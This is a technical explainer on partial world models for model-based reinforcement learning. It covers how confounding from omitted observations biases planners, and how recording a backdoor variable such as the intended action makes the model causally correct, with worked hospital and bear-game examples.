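# Causally correct partial world models for model-based planning

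## What is a partial world model, and what does a planner need from it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from the consequences of its past actions. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing at its task. The agent summarizes everything it has observed so far in an agent state, s. It chooses its next action using a policy, a rule that gives each state an action or probabilities over actions. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards.

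An agent can look for that policy by trial and error alone, or it can learn a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe or what reward it will receive, given its actions. For planning, a world model only needs to make these predictions, but researchers apply the term to video generators as well as to the models inside game-playing agents. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) found no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one.

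A planner is the part of the agent that uses the model to choose actions. It starts from the agent's current state and proposes a sequence of actions, perhaps five steps long. The model predicts the rewards that would follow, and the planner adds them up, then repeats this for other sequences. The agent performs the first action of the sequence with the highest total, receives a real observation, and plans again. Murphy calls this loop model predictive control. Other planners build a tree of possible futures, with a branch for each action and each possible response from the environment.

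A planner uses the model to evaluate action sequences, most of which the agent has never carried out from its current state. This allows a robot to rule out driving down the stairs without trying it. It also means that the model must use records of what the agent did in the past to predict what would happen if it did something else.

An open-loop plan is a fixed sequence of actions, while a closed-loop plan lets later actions depend on what the agent has seen by then. A closed-loop plan can earn much more. In an example from Murphy, an agent makes two moves, each up or down. Going down first always leads to a reward of 20. Going up first leads with equal chance to one of two places. In one, the agent earns 30 by going up again and nothing by going down, and in the other the payoffs are reversed. Each fixed sequence that begins with up is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, so the best open-loop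 plan begins with down. An agent that goes up and sees where it has landed before choosing its second move earns 30 every time. Replanning after each step does not help the open-loop planner, because it values going up first at only 15 and so never does it.

### Predicting everything, or only the reward

The most direct kind of world model predicts each observation in full. Given the agent's starting state s₀ and a proposed action, it generates the next observation, such as an image. The model is autoregressive, meaning that it uses each predicted observation, together with the next action, to predict the following one until the plan ends.

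Predicting images takes a lot of computation. Even a small color image of 96 by 96 pixels contains 27,648 numbers, while a reward is one number. A planner that compares 1,000 plans of 20 steps each would have to generate 20,000 such images before the agent moved. A tree search also has to follow a branch for each possible outcome of an action. Murphy gives the computation for exhaustive search as the number of states times the number of actions, all raised to the power of the search depth. With two actions and three possible states, a search five steps deep has 6⁵ = 7,776 paths, compared with 2⁵ = 32 if only the actions branch. There are far more than three possible images, so branching on images would produce many more paths.

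Much of the effort also goes into details that don't affect the choice. Murphy points out that a model of limited capacity may learn to predict the background and neglect a small moving object, because predicting the background reduces the average pixel error more. Yet the small object may be the only thing that matters for control. The complaint is still current. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes predicting raw observations as potentially "expensive and unnecessary", and *QQWorld* (2026), a paper on models that predict in a compressed internal space, cites the computation needed for repeated simulation during planning as a reason to avoid pixels.

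*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) uses the term partial model for a model that neither generates nor takes in everything the agent observes. The simplest kind starts from s₀, takes in the proposed actions one at a time, and predicts a reward. It keeps a summary of the simulation so far, called the model state h, and updates h after each action by a fixed calculation. The model computes the predicted reward from h at whichever step the planner needs, without generating the observations the agent would have received along the way. The best-known example is MuZero, the game-playing system introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019).

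Rezende and colleagues place the autoregressive model and the action-only model at opposite ends of one family. At each step the model receives some function of what the agent has observed and done, which they call the partial view. The model is autoregressive if the partial view is the whole observation, and action-only if the partial view is empty, which leaves it with just the starting state and the actions. Between these extremes, a partial view could be as small as one recorded number per step.

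In their comparison, the autoregressive model is slow, adds a huge number of branches to a search, and gives noisy simulations, because every generated image adds irrelevant variation. The action-only model is fast, adds no branches, and has the lowest variance. But it simulates no observations for later actions to depend on, so a planner can use it only to score open-loop plans. In Murphy's example, even a perfect action-only model would value both upward plans at 15, and the planner would never find the value of 30.

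Researchers disagree about how much a model can safely leave out. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that reconstructing pixels is never the right objective. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that exact pictures should not be the final goal, but it still considers reconstruction useful because a poor picture shows what information the compressed representation has lost. A model that outputs only rewards cannot be checked this way.

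### Confounding

Leaving a variable out of a partial model can also distort what the model learns about the rest. Rezende and colleagues give an example in a footnote: a model in a medical setting could learn that leaving the hospital increases the probability of being healthy. People who leave the hospital are healthier, on average, than people who stay, because doctors send patients home when they are getting better. The patient's condition influences both the doctor's decision and the patient's later health. A variable that does this but is missing from the model is a confounder, and statisticians have long known that confounders cause this kind of distortion. A planner that relied on such a model to improve people's health would discharge patients regardless of their condition.

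We can calculate the error using invented numbers. Suppose a doctor examines 1,000 patients and writes either "recovering" or "still ill" on each chart. A clerk who has not met the patients then reads the charts and decides who goes home. A few ill patients leave because beds are short, and a few recovering ones stay because they lack transport. Both reasons are unrelated to any patient's condition.

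| Note on the chart | Decision | Patients | Healthy a week later | Share healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering | Home | 540 | 513 | 95% |
| Recovering | Stay | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Still ill | Home | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Still ill | Stay | 360 | 180 | 50% |

Let x be the decision, y the patient's health a week later, z the note on the chart, and u the patient's full condition, which only the doctor saw. The observational conditional, p(y | x), is the distribution of y in the recorded cases where the decision was x. Of the 580 patients who went home, 521 (90%) were healthy a week later. Of the 420 who stayed, 234 (56%) were. These figures correctly describe the recorded cases, so an insurer who knows only that a patient has gone home should put the probability of that patient being healthy a week later at 90%, provided the clerk works as before.

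A planner needs a different quantity. The interventional conditional, p(y | do(x)), is the distribution of the outcome when someone sets the action to x independently of its usual causes. The do-operator, a notation that comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks the difference. To apply it, one takes the process that generated the data, removes the step that used to determine x, puts a fixed value in its place, and leaves every other step as it was. Written out over the patient's condition, the two conditionals are:

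p(y | x) = Σ_u p(u | x) p(y | x, u)

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_u p(u) p(y | x, u)

The last factor, the outcome for a patient in condition u after decision x, is the same in both lines, and only the weights differ. The observational conditional weights each condition by how common it is among patients who received that decision, while the interventional conditional weights it by how common it is among all patients. Of the patients who went home, 7% were "still ill" on the chart, compared with 40% if the hospital sent everybody home.

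If the data include neither u nor any variable between u and x, the second quantity generally cannot be determined. Rezende and colleagues stress that this is true however much data there is and however flexible the model. With a thousand times as many discharges, we would only estimate the 90% more precisely.

The chart rescues the calculation. The patient's condition affected the clerk's decision only through the note, which makes z a backdoor variable: a recorded variable through which the whole influence of the confounder on the action passes. Among patients with the same note, those who went home and those who stayed do not differ systematically in their condition, because the clerk had no further information about it. The share of healthy patients in each row of the table therefore reflects the effect of the decision on that group. What remains is to average the groups with the weights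 they have in the whole hospital, before any decision. This is backdoor adjustment:

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(z) p(y | x, z)

When z is included, the interventional conditional is the sum of p(u) p(z | u) p(y | x, u) over u and z. The product of the first two factors equals p(z) p(u | z). Once z is known, x adds no information about u, so summing p(u | z) p(y | x, u) over u gives p(y | x, z), which does not depend on u.

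In the invented hospital, 60% of the notes read "recovering" and 40% read "still ill". Sending everybody home would leave 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 65% of them healthy after a week. Keeping everybody in would leave 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 74% healthy. In the raw records, 90% of the patients sent home were healthy after a week, compared with 56% of those kept in, so adjusting for the notes reverses the order.

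The formula works even though the note is much cruder than the doctor's examination. A backdoor variable can leave out things about the patient that affect recovery, as long as those things influenced the decision only through that variable. The formula also requires coverage, which means that every action the planner wants to evaluate must occur in the data with positive probability for each value of z. If the clerk had never sent an ill patient home, the third row of the table would be empty and could not be calculated from the other three.

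The same ingredients serve for more than blanket decisions. Suppose a new rule ψ(x | z) gives the probability of each decision for each note. The distribution of outcomes under that rule is

p_do(ψ)(y) = Σ_z p(z) Σ_x ψ(x | z) p(y | x, z)

A rule that sends home exactly the patients marked "recovering" would leave 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 77% healthy. That beats both blanket decisions and the clerk's 75.5%. The rule corresponds to a closed-loop plan, since the decision depends on something learned beforehand.

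### What "causally correct" means

Replacing the clerk's habits with a rule ψ is an intervention, which Rezende and colleagues define as a change that replaces one or more steps in the process that generated the data. They call a learned model causally correct with respect to a set of interventions if it remains accurate after any intervention in the set. In symbols, with p for the real process and q for the model, if q ≈ p, then q_do(ψ) ≈ p_do(ψ) for every do(ψ) in the set.

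For a planning agent, the relevant interventions are changes of policy. The behavior policy is the rule that chose the actions in the training data, like the clerk's habits in the hospital. The planning policy, ψ, is a different rule, whose actions the planner tries out inside the model. A planner can improve on the behavior policy only by departing from it, so a model that is accurate only under that policy is of little use for planning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* states the more general requirement that a useful world model predict both how observations vary together and how the environment changes under intervention.

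The condition "if q ≈ p" distinguishes this failure from a lack of training. A model can predict badly under a new policy because it had too little data or capacity, and more of either may fix the problem. A causally incorrect model can predict badly under a new policy even if it fits the training data perfectly.

The word "correct" also means little until someone has named the set. The adjusted hospital figures hold for any discharge rule a clerk could apply from the chart. They do not cover a rule that uses the doctor's full examination, because the table has no entries for anything more detailed than the note. They would also fail if the hospital switched to a better antibiotic, which would change p(y | x, z) itself. Rezende and colleagues similarly limit their claim to changes of policy and leave other changes to the environment for later work.

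Testing a model on new data from the same source does not expose the error. A model that has learned the observational conditional predicts that 90% of discharged patients will be healthy in a week, and this will hold for next month's discharges as long as the clerk decides as before. But if a planner acts on the prediction and discharges everyone, only 65% will be healthy in a week.

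## How does leaving out observations mislead the planner?

In the hospital example, the doctor knew things about the patients that a model of decisions and outcomes leaves out. The same problem can arise when an agent learns from its own past. While the agent was collecting data, its behavior policy used its observations to choose each action. A partial model then learns from the actions and rewards without most of those observations. Rezende and colleagues illustrate the problem with FuzzyBear, a game with two moves.

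The agent starts in state s₀, and its first action, a₀, is to visit a forest. There it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability 0.5, and this bear is the new state, s₁. The agent sees the bear and then chooses its second action, a₁, either hugging it or running away. Hugging the teddy gives a reward, r₂, of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away from either gives 0. The best policy is to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, which gives an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 per visit.

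An action-only model of this game predicts r₂ from s₀, a₀ and a₁, and has no input for the bear. It is an uncorrected partial model, because it lacks the extra variable that Rezende and colleagues go on to add. Suppose it learns from a behavior policy that makes the right choice with probability q, whichever bear it meets, and the wrong choice otherwise. With q = 0.9, 1,000 visits would typically produce these records:

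| Bear | Action | Visits | Reward per visit | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teddy | Hug | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Teddy | Run | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Grizzly | Hug | 50 | −0.5 | −25 |
| Grizzly | Run | 450 | 0 | 0 |

The 500 hugs earned 425 in total, so the model learns that "visit, hug" is worth 0.85. But an agent that hugged every bear would hug 500 teddies and 500 grizzlies, and would average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. Because the behavior policy chose its action after observing the bear, a recorded hug is evidence that the bear was a teddy, but a hug planned before the agent enters the forest is not.

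### Where the behavior policy enters the prediction

To derive what the model learns, we start with the observational conditional and split it by the bear:

p(r₂ | s₀, a₀, a₁) = Σ_s₁ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀, a₁) p(r₂ | s₁, a₁)

The last factor is the reward for doing a₁ to a particular bear, which depends only on the game. The first factor is the probability of each bear among the recorded visits in which the agent did a₁. Bayes' rule gives it as

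p(s₁ | s₀, a₀, a₁) = p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s₁) / Σ_s′ p(s′ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s′)

where π is the behavior policy and s′ runs over both bears. The model's prediction therefore depends on how the agent used to behave. The interventional conditional, in which the planner sets both actions without regard to the bear, is

p(r₂ | s₀, do(a₀), do(a₁)) = Σ_s₁ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) p(r₂ | s₁, a₁)

This formula weights each bear by how often the forest produces it, and π has disappeared.

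For a policy that is right with probability q, the share of teddies among the hugged bears is 0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q. The uncorrected model therefore assigns "visit, hug" a value of q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−0.5) = 1.5q − 0.5. The true value is 0.25 for every q, so the error is 1.5(q − 0.5). The error is zero when the agent chooses at random and grows as the agent gets better. It is negative when q is below 0.5. With q = 0.1, the model assigns hugging a value of −0.35, so a planner that uses it will always run and get no reward, although hugging every bear would give an average reward of 0.25.

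Agents usually explore by taking a random action some of the time, which reduces the error only slowly. Rezende and colleagues calculate what the model learns from an otherwise optimal policy that acts at random with probability ε. A random choice between two actions is right half the time, so q = 1 − ε/2 and the predicted value is 1 − 0.75ε. Without exploration, the model predicts a reward of 1.0, twice what any policy can earn in this forest. The prediction falls to 0.25 only when every action is random.

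The same mechanism affects an agent that learns from data someone else collected. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes logged decisions that depended on a variable missing from the log. A model learned from such a log predicts the wrong state transitions for any policy without access to that variable.

### When the error changes the decision

An inflated prediction does no harm if the planner would have chosen the same action anyway. In FuzzyBear the agent has to go to the forest, so the overestimate can't change its first move. Rezende and colleagues therefore add a second game, AvoidFuzzyBear, in which the agent can also stay at home for a guaranteed reward of 0.6. Staying at home is best, because no policy can earn more than 0.5 in the forest.

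The planner compares the value of staying at home, 0.6, with the model's prediction for the forest, 1.5q − 0.5, so it chooses the forest whenever q exceeds 1.1 / 1.5, or about 0.73. An agent whose behavior policy was otherwise optimal would have to act at random more than 53% of the time to bring the prediction below 0.6. A correct model would value the two forest plans at 0.25 and 0, so even an open-loop planner would stay at home.

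How much the agent loses depends on what it does once it gets there. If it follows its plan and hugs whichever bear it meets, it earns 0.25 on average. If it replans after seeing the bear, the bear is part of its new starting state, so the model can correctly predict the reward for hugging that bear. The agent then hugs only teddies and earns 0.5 on average. Replanning recovers most of the loss, but the agent would still have done better by staying at home.

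The bias does not affect the first action of any plan, because the model receives the starting state, which contains everything the behavior policy used to choose that action. Rezende and colleagues point out that the value predicted from s₀ and a₀ alone is therefore correct, and that the bias begins with a₁.

Collecting more experience this way makes the prediction worse. An agent that replans in the forest hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies, so its new data come from a policy with q close to 1. A model retrained on those data will value "visit, hug" at nearly 1.0. The agent has no bad experience with hugging grizzlies to learn from, because by then it no longer hugs them. (If q were exactly 1, the data would also lack coverage, and even a model that recorded the bear could not learn what hugging a grizzly pays.)

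### Why the model passes its tests

As with next month's discharges in the hospital, new visits under the same behavior policy will match the model's prediction of 0.85 for hugging. The model also passes a stricter test, in which we simulate the behavior policy inside the model by choosing hugs and runs as often as that policy did. At q = 0.9 the policy hugged on half its visits, so the simulation predicts an average reward of 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425. The 1,000 recorded visits earned a total of 425, which is also 0.425 per visit.

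This agreement is no accident of the numbers. Averaging the predictions for each action, weighted by how often the behavior policy took that action, gives back the average reward of the behavior policy:

Σ_a₁ p(a₁ | s₀, a₀) E[r₂ | s₀, a₀, a₁] = E[r₂ | s₀, a₀]

In the forest, both sides equal 0.75q − 0.25. The overestimate for hugging does not show up in the average because the model counts hugs of teddies and grizzlies in the proportions in which they occurred.

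The prediction of 0.425 is correct only for an agent that looks at the bear. An agent that chose by tossing a coin, as the simulation does, would hug half the bears of each kind and earn 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. To expose the fault, a tester would have to make the agent carry out planned actions regardless of what it saw and compare the rewards with the predictions.

### Longer plans

In a longer plan, the model can make this mistake at every step after the first. Rezende and colleagues give a recursion for the predictions that an uncorrected model would reach with perfect training. To use it, one has to know the behavior policy and the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the probability of each next state after a given state and action. The recursion keeps track of how probable each state is at step t of the plan, and it alternates between two calculations. The first applies the environment's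 transitions:

p(sₜ | s₀, a₀ … aₜ₋₁) = Σ_sₜ₋₁ p(sₜ₋₁ | s₀, a₀ … aₜ₋₁) p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The second takes in the next action:

p(sₜ | s₀, a₀ … aₜ) = p(sₜ | s₀, a₀ … aₜ₋₁) π(aₜ | sₜ) / Σ_s′ p(s′ | s₀, a₀ … aₜ₋₁) π(aₜ | s′)

The model's predicted reward for the step is the average of r(sₜ, aₜ) under the second distribution. The planner adds up these predictions over the plan and picks the action sequence with the highest total. A correct open-loop prediction would apply the transitions at each step and skip the second calculation, which uses Bayes' rule to treat the planned action as evidence about the state, like a sensor reading.

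The errors can build on one another because the altered probabilities feed into the next step. Suppose the agent meets the same bear on three days in a row and makes a fresh choice each day, with q = 0.9. Each hug in the plan multiplies the odds that the bear is a teddy by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 9 to 1, 81 to 1 and then 729 to 1, although the model has received no information except the plan. The model predicts rewards of 0.85, 0.98 and almost 1.00 for the three hugs, or 2.83 in total. Hugging an unknown bear three times actually earns 0.75 on average.

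The size of the error also depends on the order of the actions. In a plan that runs on the first day and hugs on the second, the run moves the odds to 1 to 9 and the hug moves them back to 1 to 1. The model then values the hug at 0.25, which is correct. So subtracting a fixed amount cannot repair the predictions, and the model gets the ranking of the plans wrong as well as their values.

### Why more data or a larger network cannot help

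As in the hospital example, neither more data nor a more flexible model removes the error. A second forest example shows why. In this forest, 90% of the bears are teddies, and the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to hug, without looking at the bear. Nine in ten hugs give a reward of 1 and the rest give −0.5, while running gives 0.

The first forest, with q = 0.9, produces exactly the same frequencies of actions and rewards as the second. Yet hugging every bear would earn 0.25 in the first forest and 0.85 in the second. A model that receives only actions and rewards cannot distinguish the forests, however many visits it learns from. The effect of hugging is not identifiable from these data, because hugging has different effects in two processes that generate the same data.

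In half of the recorded visits, the agent hugged the bear and received an average reward of 0.85. In the other half it ran, and a hug could have given any reward from −0.5 to 1. The average reward for hugging every bear must therefore lie between 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.175 and 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.925. Staying at home gives 0.6, which is inside this range, so the records are not enough to determine which plan is better. More visits would give more precise estimates of the two ends of the range but would not bring them closer together.

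*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that a class of neural network models can represent any causal process over a finite set of discrete variables, including the results of every intervention. Limited capacity therefore cannot explain a failure to learn the right model. The paper also proves that for almost every such process, some model in the class matches the observational data perfectly but predicts interventions or counterfactuals incorrectly. Training on observational data gives no reason to prefer the right model to one of these, so conclusions about interventions require added assumptions about which variables influence which.

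Recent work repeats this warning. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, argue that more data, memory and computation would not eventually solve every decision problem. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) requires enough coverage of the actions, and a valid argument that the data identify their effects, before a predictor of outcomes from histories and actions is treated as an interventional world model.

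An agent's designers have an advantage over an analyst of someone else's hospital records, because they built the policy and can record how it chose its actions. The correction by Rezende and colleagues uses this information.

### When an uncorrected model is safe

*Shaking the foundations* (2021), a report on using sequence models for control, concludes that conditioning on actions does no harm where there is no confounder. It adds that the effect could not be significant in many practical domains.

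Leaving out observations is safe if the behavior policy ignores everything it observes after s₀. Then π(a₁ | s₁) is the same for every s₁ and cancels out of the fraction, which leaves the interventional formula. The policy may also respond to observations that have no bearing on later rewards. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) gives a similar condition for networks that directly estimate the value of a short sequence of actions. Their estimates are unbiased if the sequence is independent of the states the agent passes through while carrying it out.

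Rezende and colleagues considered collecting data with such a policy but rejected the idea for complex environments, because an agent that ignores what it sees needs an enormous amount of data to reach interesting states. If only one sequence of 20 actions leads to a reward, an agent choosing randomly between two actions at each step will find it about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

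Deterministic environments are safe too. If s₀ and a₀ determine s₁, the next action cannot reveal anything more about it. This holds only if the agent could have known s₁ in advance. The order of a shuffled deck is fixed before the first draw, but an agent that has not seen the order is in the same position as one that meets a random bear. Chance events after the agent's last action do no harm, since no action could have responded to them.

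Li and colleagues show that an almost deterministic environment only partly protects the planner from being misled. They compare the distribution of states in the recorded data with the distribution that would result if an agent replayed the recorded action sequences without using observations. If each transition follows a fixed rule with probability 1 − δ, the two distributions over a sequence of n actions differ by at most 3(1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ⁻¹) in total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With δ = 0.01 and two actions, the limit is 0.03.

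However, this guarantee holds on average over the recorded sequences, and a planner looks for the best sequence. Li and colleagues prove that the sequence it picks can be very bad even when the average error is small, because the value estimate cannot distinguish a rare lucky success from one the agent could achieve reliably by watching what happens.

Suppose that in a third forest, 99% of the bears are grizzlies and the behavior policy makes the right choice 99.9% of the time. It hugs on only 1.1% of its visits, but 91% of the bears it hugs are teddies. The uncorrected model therefore assigns "visit, hug" a value of 0.86, while hugging every bear would earn an average of −0.485. If an agent replayed the recorded mixture of hugs and runs without looking at the bears, its average reward per visit would differ from the recorded average by only about 0.015. A planner using the uncorrected model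 in AvoidFuzzyBear would still leave home for this forest.

To rule out such cases, Li and colleagues need a stronger condition, which requires the recorded states to be close to the replayed ones for every action sequence in the data. The third forest is far from meeting this condition, because 91% of the recorded hugs involve teddies, compared with 1% when the agent hugs without looking.

A model that leaves out observations is still safe only for simulating the behavior policy, where the errors for individual actions cancel, as they did in the 0.425 above. Such simulations are enough to estimate how well an agent is already doing, and retraining the model whenever the policy changes keeps the estimate accurate. They are not enough for planning, because a planner that picks the action sequence with the highest predicted reward is no longer simulating the behavior policy.

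## How does the correction work, and why is it valid?

The designers of an agent can record how it chose each action because, as Rezende and colleagues put it, "we can fully control the agent's graph", meaning the network of computations that leads from the agent's observations to its action. They pick a quantity between the agent state s and the action a that can serve as the backdoor variable, z, and save it with the action. If the program has no suitable quantity, they can add one.

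### Splitting the policy in two

The correction first changes how the agent chooses actions, then changes the model. Instead of drawing its action directly from a behavior policy π(a | s), the agent draws z from a distribution m(z | s) and then draws its action from π(a | z), with no further access to s.

A simple choice of z is the intended action, which the policy selects before random exploration may replace it. With probability 1 − ε the agent carries out its intention, and with probability ε it picks one of the nₐ available actions at random, so

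π(a | z) = (1 − ε) [a = z] + ε / nₐ

where [a = z] is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. An agent that already explores this way doesn't have to behave any differently. It only has to keep a record of what it intended.

To see what the record achieves, consider how an action comes to be associated with a later outcome. Let e be the environment's hidden state and y the data it produces, such as images and rewards. *Causally Correct Partial Models*, an unsigned set of reading notes on the work of Rezende's group, traces two routes between the action a₁ and the result y₂. One is the effect of acting:

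a₁ → e₂ → y₂

The other runs through the causes of the action:

a₁ ← s₁ ← y₁ ← e₁ → e₂ → y₂

In the forest, e₁ is the bear. Statisticians call this second route a backdoor path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the action. With the two-stage policy, this path begins a₁ ← z₁ ← s₁. Among recorded moments with the same history and the same z₁, the agent's action depends only on chance, so any difference in outcome between the actions is an effect of acting. Recording s₁ or y₁ would also block the path, but a partial model is meant to avoid predicting such large objects.

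### Training the model and simulating with it

The corrected model starts a simulation by computing its first summary, h₁, from the agent's real state s₀ and the first action a₀. From h₁ it predicts y₁, which for planning can be just the reward and the expected future return. It also predicts z₁, the value that the agent's own policy would produce at that point. It then takes in a value of z₁ and an action a₁ and computes the next summary, and so on:

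hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, zₜ, aₜ)

Here f is a recurrent neural network, which applies the same learned calculation at every step. An uncorrected partial model differs only in using hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, aₜ) and not predicting z. Neither model needs a z₀, because both receive s₀ itself.

While collecting data, the agent logs four things at each step: its state sₜ, the backdoor variable zₜ, the executed action aₜ, and the resulting data yₜ₊₁. Training then uses short stretches of this log. The model receives the agent state from the start of the stretch only and steps through the recorded values of z and a. At each step, training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the recorded y and the recorded z, which means minimizing

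−Σₜ [log p(yₜ | hₜ) + log p(zₜ | hₜ)]

The designers know m, so they can also train p(z | h) on the whole distribution m(z | sₜ) rather than on the one value the agent drew. Rezende and colleagues do this by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If an agent intends to hug a teddy with probability 0.9 and run with probability 0.1, each meeting with a teddy then adds both probabilities to the training data, rather than only the intention the agent drew.

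After training, a planner can simulate any planning policy ψ(a | h, z) as follows:

1. Choose the first action a₀ from the real state s₀, and compute h₁.
2. Predict the reward from the current h.
3. Draw z from p(z | h).
4. Choose an action from ψ(a | h, z).
5. Compute the next h from h, z and the action, and return to step 2.

Averaged over many simulations, one pass through steps 3 to 5 and the prediction that follows gives

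p_do(ψ)(yₜ₊₁ | hₜ) = Σ_zₜ p(zₜ | hₜ) Σ_aₜ ψ(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ) p(yₜ₊₁ | hₜ₊₁)

This is the hospital formula for a new discharge rule, applied at one step of a simulation. The distribution p(z | h) replaces the shares of the two notes among all patients, and p(yₜ₊₁ | hₜ₊₁) replaces the table of outcomes for each note and decision. The planner can try different choices of ψ without retraining. Importance weighting, another remedy, requires a new fit for each ψ.

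### The correction in the forest

Suppose that z is the intended action, and that the agent intends the right action with probability 0.9 whichever bear it meets. Exploration replaces 20% of the intentions with a random choice between hugging and running. Half of those random choices match the intention anyway, so the agent departs from its intention on 10% of its visits. A thousand visits would typically produce these records:

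| Intended action | Executed action | Visits | Teddies among them | Total reward | Reward per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | Hug | 450 | 405 | 382.5 | 0.85 |
| Hug | Run | 50 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Run | Hug | 50 | 5 | −17.5 | −0.35 |
| Run | Run | 450 | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The uncorrected model doesn't use the first column. It learns that 500 hugs earned a total reward of 365, or 0.73 each, so a planner using it would still give up a guaranteed 0.6 at home.

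The corrected model learns the two hugging rows separately. Hugging is worth 0.85 after an intention to hug and −0.35 after an intention to run. It also learns that the agent intends to hug on half of all its visits, because 500 of the 1,000 records begin with that intention. A planner that wants to evaluate hugging every bear therefore gets

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25

which is the correct value.

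The two models learn from the same 500 hugs and differ only in how they weight them. The uncorrected model weights each intention by its frequency among the recorded hugs, 90% of which followed an intention to hug, so it predicts 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × (−0.35) = 0.73. The corrected model weights each intention by its frequency before the action is chosen. The simulation therefore has to draw an intention (step 3) before the planner chooses an action (step 4). If the planner chose "hug" first and then drew an intention from the recorded hugs, the weights would again be 0.9 and 0.1, and the full error would return.

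The planner can also do better than hugging every bear. Hugging when z is "hug" and running when z is "run" gives 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425. No other rule based on the intention does as well. Always running gives 0, and doing the opposite of the intention gives −0.175. In AvoidFuzzyBear, the planner stays at home because the 0.6 it can get there is more than 0.425.

None of these values depends on how much the agent explored. If it explored on only 2% of visits, the rows would contain different numbers of visits, but a hug after an intention to run would still average −0.35, because exploration doesn't depend on the bear. Rezende and colleagues point out that a perfectly trained corrected model is the same for any ε above zero. The uncorrected model's value for hugging, however, would rise from 0.73 to 0.84 with 2% exploration. Less exploration would also leave fewer informative records.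 The third row would shrink from 50 visits to 5, and with no exploration it would be empty.

The table also helps to explain a detail of the training. To get more out of each recorded trajectory, Rezende's group replays it several times, and draws a new z each time instead of storing the old one. They can't simply draw it from m, because the record already contains the action that followed. The new value has to come from

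p(z | s, a) = m(z | s) π(a | z) / Σ_z′ m(z′ | s) π(a | z′)

Suppose the agent met a teddy and ran. Under m alone, the probability that it intended to hug is 0.9. But the agent runs only 10% of the time when it intends to hug, and 90% of the time when it intends to run. The two intentions have weights of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, so they are equally likely. This matches the table, where the agent had intended to hug 45 of the 90 teddies it ran from.

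### Why it works for plans of any length

The proof in the appendix to the 2020 paper compares autoregressive, uncorrected and corrected models. All three take actions only as inputs and have no step that determines them, so setting an action in the model is the same as conditioning on it. In the real world, the behavior policy determined the actions, so the two operations can differ. A model is causally correct if, when perfectly trained, it predicts p(yₙ₊₁ | s₀, do(a₀ … aₙ)).

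The autoregressive model is causally correct. The real probability of a whole sequence of observations is a product with one factor for each observation, given the ones before it. The factor for yₜ doesn't depend on the actions from aₜ onward, since a later action can't change an earlier observation. For the remaining actions, it makes no difference whether someone set them or the behavior policy chose them, because the policy used only the agent state, which is a function of s₀ and the observations and actions already in the factor. The factor is therefore p(yₜ | s₀, a₀ … aₜ₋₁, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which is what an autoregressive model learns.

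*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper on world models for robot arms, proves the one-step version of this result. If the complete recorded history H contains everything the behavior policy used to choose the action a, then p(s′ | H, a) = p(s′ | H, do(a)), where s′ is the next state. Hidden properties of the environment, such as the mass or friction of the objects the robot pushes, make predictions uncertain, but they cause confounding only if they also influenced the choice of action through something unrecorded. For example, if the data came from a controller that used an extra sensor whose readings nobody logged, the equality fails even for a model that predicts every recorded image.

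An uncorrected model fails the test because, as in the forest, it learns the observational conditional, p(yₙ₊₁ | s₀, a₀ … aₙ).

For the corrected model, we again start from the real environment with all the actions set, but split the outcome according to the values of z along the way. Dropping the later actions from each factor and replacing set actions with recorded ones gives

p(yₙ₊₁ | s₀, do(a₀ … aₙ)) = Σ_z₁…zₙ p(yₙ₊₁ | s₀, a₀ … aₙ, z₁ … zₙ) Πₜ p(zₜ | s₀, a₀ … aₜ₋₁, z₁ … zₜ₋₁)

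where the product runs from t = 1 to n. The corrected model learns every factor on the right. The first is its prediction of y from hₙ₊₁, and the others are its predictions of zₜ from hₜ.

The step that needs justifying is the replacement of set actions with recorded ones. In the forest, it requires that a recorded hug reveal nothing more about the bear once we know the intention. Bayes' rule gives

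p(s₁ | s₀, a₀, z₁, a₁) = p(s₁ | s₀, a₀, z₁) π(a₁ | z₁) / Σ_s′ p(s′ | s₀, a₀, z₁) π(a₁ | z₁)

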